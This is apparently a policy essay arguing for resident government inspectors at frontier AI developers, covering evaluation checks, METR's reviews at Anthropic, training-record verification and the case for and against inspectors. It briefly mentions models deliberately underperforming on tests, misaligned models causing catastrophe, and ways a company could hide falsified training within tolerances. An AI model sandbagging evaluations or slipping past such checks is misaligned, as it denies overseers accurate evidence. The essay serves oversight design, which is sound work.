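To check evaluations, the resident staff might trace 20 reported results back to the original transcripts. They would confirm that the company tested the right version of the model and had not dropped any bad runs. Before a hacking test, they would also try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. All four incidents that Anthropic described happened in tests built by one outside partner. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Checking the connection would have taken a few minutes and would probably have revealed the error.

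Resident government staff would compare the list of accounts that can copy the model's parameters with the list of current employees. They could also try to move a harmless file the same size as the parameters out of the building and see whether anyone noticed.

The three jobs need different people. The evaluation specialist should have built tests for AI agents and understand reinforcement learning well enough to spot a model that is deliberately underperforming. She would need a security clearance if the tests used classified knowledge of weapons or hacking. The security specialist would need a clearance to read intelligence about who is trying to steal the model. The specialist on internal use should be a software engineer who has examined safety arguments before. This person could probably start without waiting the many months a clearance can take, because a company's commercial secrets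 are not classified.

Monthly or quarterly checks like DCMA's would be too slow at an AI developer, since OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first public warning about the model. Resident staff should carry out checks when specific events occur, such as each approval of internal use, and do fewer checks on a fixed schedule.

### Who has proposed this

Dario Amodei proposed something close to resident government staff in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. As a precedent, Amodei cited bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*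 (2026) that the comparison fails because a bank supervisor has legal authority, while an evaluator at Anthropic has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it.

Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for other companies. It first chose the consultancy Accenture, and each of the two expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes evaluators who would observe models during training and follow the decisions about them, and acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. In October the company also gave access to a team from METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees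 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Other proposals give the work to government. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a possible system in which a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce security standards. Its staff would visit companies to inspect them but would not live on site. They would also read quarterly risk reports and run their own simulated attacks. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further, but only for a project run by the government. Technical teams there would report dangerous capabilities to the project's board, its internal auditors and a separate group that estimates risk. An engineer who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously.

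A resident government office at a private AI company would combine the RAND proposal's legal authority with the continuous presence that Amodei wants.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what an outsider can learn inside a frontier developer. It published a review in October 2026 and a much deeper assessment in November, on different terms:

| | October review | November assessment |
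|---|---|---|
| Question | Could misaligned models cause a catastrophe? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto or redact the review | Could redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
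| Main finding | Risk was low as of July | Models were improving about twice as fast as before |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported the October review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

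For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI's help with research, but was very uncertain about this share.

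The public again got a more reassuring account than METR. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

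Neither public statement was false, but an official deciding whether to bring a review forward would care a great deal about the difference between "not yet" and "plausibly already". That is the practical reason to order the underlying record.

An outsider can also catch simple mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, as it judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

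Readers of the November assessment cannot do that kind of checking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full version. Government staff with a legal right to the records could read them without a subpoena and without revealing them to competitors.

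METR's access had limits too. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Anthropic volunteered for the scrutiny, so its cooperation is a poor guide to how a reluctant company would behave.

### Can inspectors trust a training record?

A company that wanted to hide a training run could simply leave it out of the compute record. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to catch this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). His system has three parts:

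1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves evidence of the parameters in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, with enough detail to show how the run produced those parameters.
3. Governments track the sale of AI chips, so that nobody can assemble a large unregistered cluster.

If a company uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for an unreported run, inspectors who pick 60 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one of the 5,000. If nobody has tampered with the chips, that chip's parameters will match no transcript.

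Inspectors can test a transcript by repeating part of the training. They start from one saved checkpoint, use the recorded data and settings, and check whether they reproduce the next checkpoint. The 145-day run in the earlier example would divide into about 1,450 segments of 2.4 hours. Repeating 30 of them would cost $14.4 million in computing, about 2 percent of the run's cost. Inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one falsified segment if the company had falsified 10 percent of them, and a 26 percent chance if it had falsified only 1 percent.

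Chips also round numbers slightly differently each time, so a repeated segment never matches exactly. Inspectors have to accept small differences, and a careful cheat might hide a change within them.

Later researchers have worked on the weak points. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. An inspector can check whether a saved checkpoint shows this effect for the data in the transcript. If it doesn't, the company may have trained on something else. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues combined six approaches, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programs. They acknowledged that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

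A US agency could start with a much simpler check, comparing the site's electricity bill with the energy the run needs. If each of the 100,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run needs about 486,000 megawatt-hours. A bill for 700,000 megawatt-hours would mean that the site was also doing a lot of other work. That work might have been serving customers, but the resident staff would know to ask about it.

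With mature versions of these methods, inspectors could establish roughly how much computing a training run used and whether a transcript accounts for a model, but they could not tell from the transcript whether the model is dangerous. The methods also suit pretraining much better than post-training, where a few thousand harmful examples could change a model's behavior and inspectors who rerun random segments could easily miss them.

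### The case against letting officials in

Companies worry first about trade secrets. An inspector who learns how a company made its reinforcement learning more efficient will still know it if she takes a job at a competitor. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authorization commits a crime, but proving that someone used an idea is hard. Congress could bar inspectors from working for any frontier developer for two years after they leave the agency. The agency can also leave most records on site, and it can check a test result without knowing why a training method works.

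A government repository would be an obvious target for thieves. In 2015 hackers took background-check records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, apparently without reaching anything sensitive. The agency should therefore never hold a copy of a model's parameters, and should keep transcripts of successful hacking tests at the company. A breach of the agency would then expose training plans and summaries, which would still be a serious loss but a much smaller one.

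Qualified people are scarce. At DCMA's rate of 1,476 hours per person a year, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come to about 780 hours of work, all on one question. A resident team of six would have nearly 8,900 hours a year, enough for about eleven such investigations and nothing else. The agency could not inspect everything, which is another reason to keep the list of records short. It would also be competing for staff with the companies it inspects. Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation with Accenture averages $200 million a year, 20 times the current budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress would have to let the agency pay far more than normal federal salaries.

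Resident staff might also be captured by the company they oversee, as at a weapons plant. The temptation is greater at an AI company, which can offer an inspector several times her salary. Private evaluators have ties to AI companies too. Gyges notes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Repeat checks by staff from another office and the two-year ban would both help.

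The danger of political misuse is harder to remove. DoD labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, and a White House that wanted to punish a company could do much more to it if government staff worked in its offices. Congress can limit this danger by listing the records in the statute and requiring the same checks at every company. It can also have inspectors report problems but let only the head of the agency stop a model, with a written finding that a court can review. But a president who appoints a loyal head could still have the agency judge one company's records more harshly than another's.

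Finally, DCMA can recommend withholding payment, but an AI agency would have no payment to withhold. Mitch and colleagues list other penalties, including fines that increase with each violation, suspension of operations and public disclosure. A simpler penalty is to start the clock on a review only when the record is complete, so that evaluation results delivered three days late delay approval by three days. For a company with 100,000 idle chips at $2 per chip per hour, that delay costs $14.4 million, far more than New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The company could reduce the loss by giving the chips other work. Delaying the review works as a penalty only if the agency has approval power, so an agency with only a right to inspect would need the fines.

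### Government staff or private auditors?

Private auditors could do much of this work, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The two kinds of inspector differ in several ways:

| | Government staff | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Statute | The company's consent, unless a law requires the audit |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or a fee on developers | Usually the company |
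| Classified tests | Yes, with clearances | Only if the government clears them |
| Hiring | Slow, with limits on pay | Fast, at market rates |
| Main pressure | Politicians and future employers | Fear of losing the client or the access |

The best-known weakness of private audits is that the audited company pays the auditor. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment, but it still needs the company's permission to enter.

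Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems from other industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They recommended that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical audits of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, and tests that only require using the model. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

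That division is mostly right, but security checks should be split between private auditors and government staff. A private firm can check whether a company removes the accounts of people who leave, but only government staff can compare the company's defenses with classified intelligence about a foreign spy agency's methods. Government staff should also check evaluations and approvals of internal use, because those lead directly to decisions about dangerous models. For the rest, the agency could choose the auditor, pay it from a fee on all frontier developers, and receive the unredacted report.

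Outside evaluators such as METR would still be needed alongside a government office, because they publish their findings. METR's readers know that Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence, and roughly what kind of evidence it was. The public cannot learn this about CAISI's tests, because CAISI has stopped publishing its findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes. Congress could give resident government staff a similar protection by requiring the agency to publish a summary of each review and state what it left out and why.
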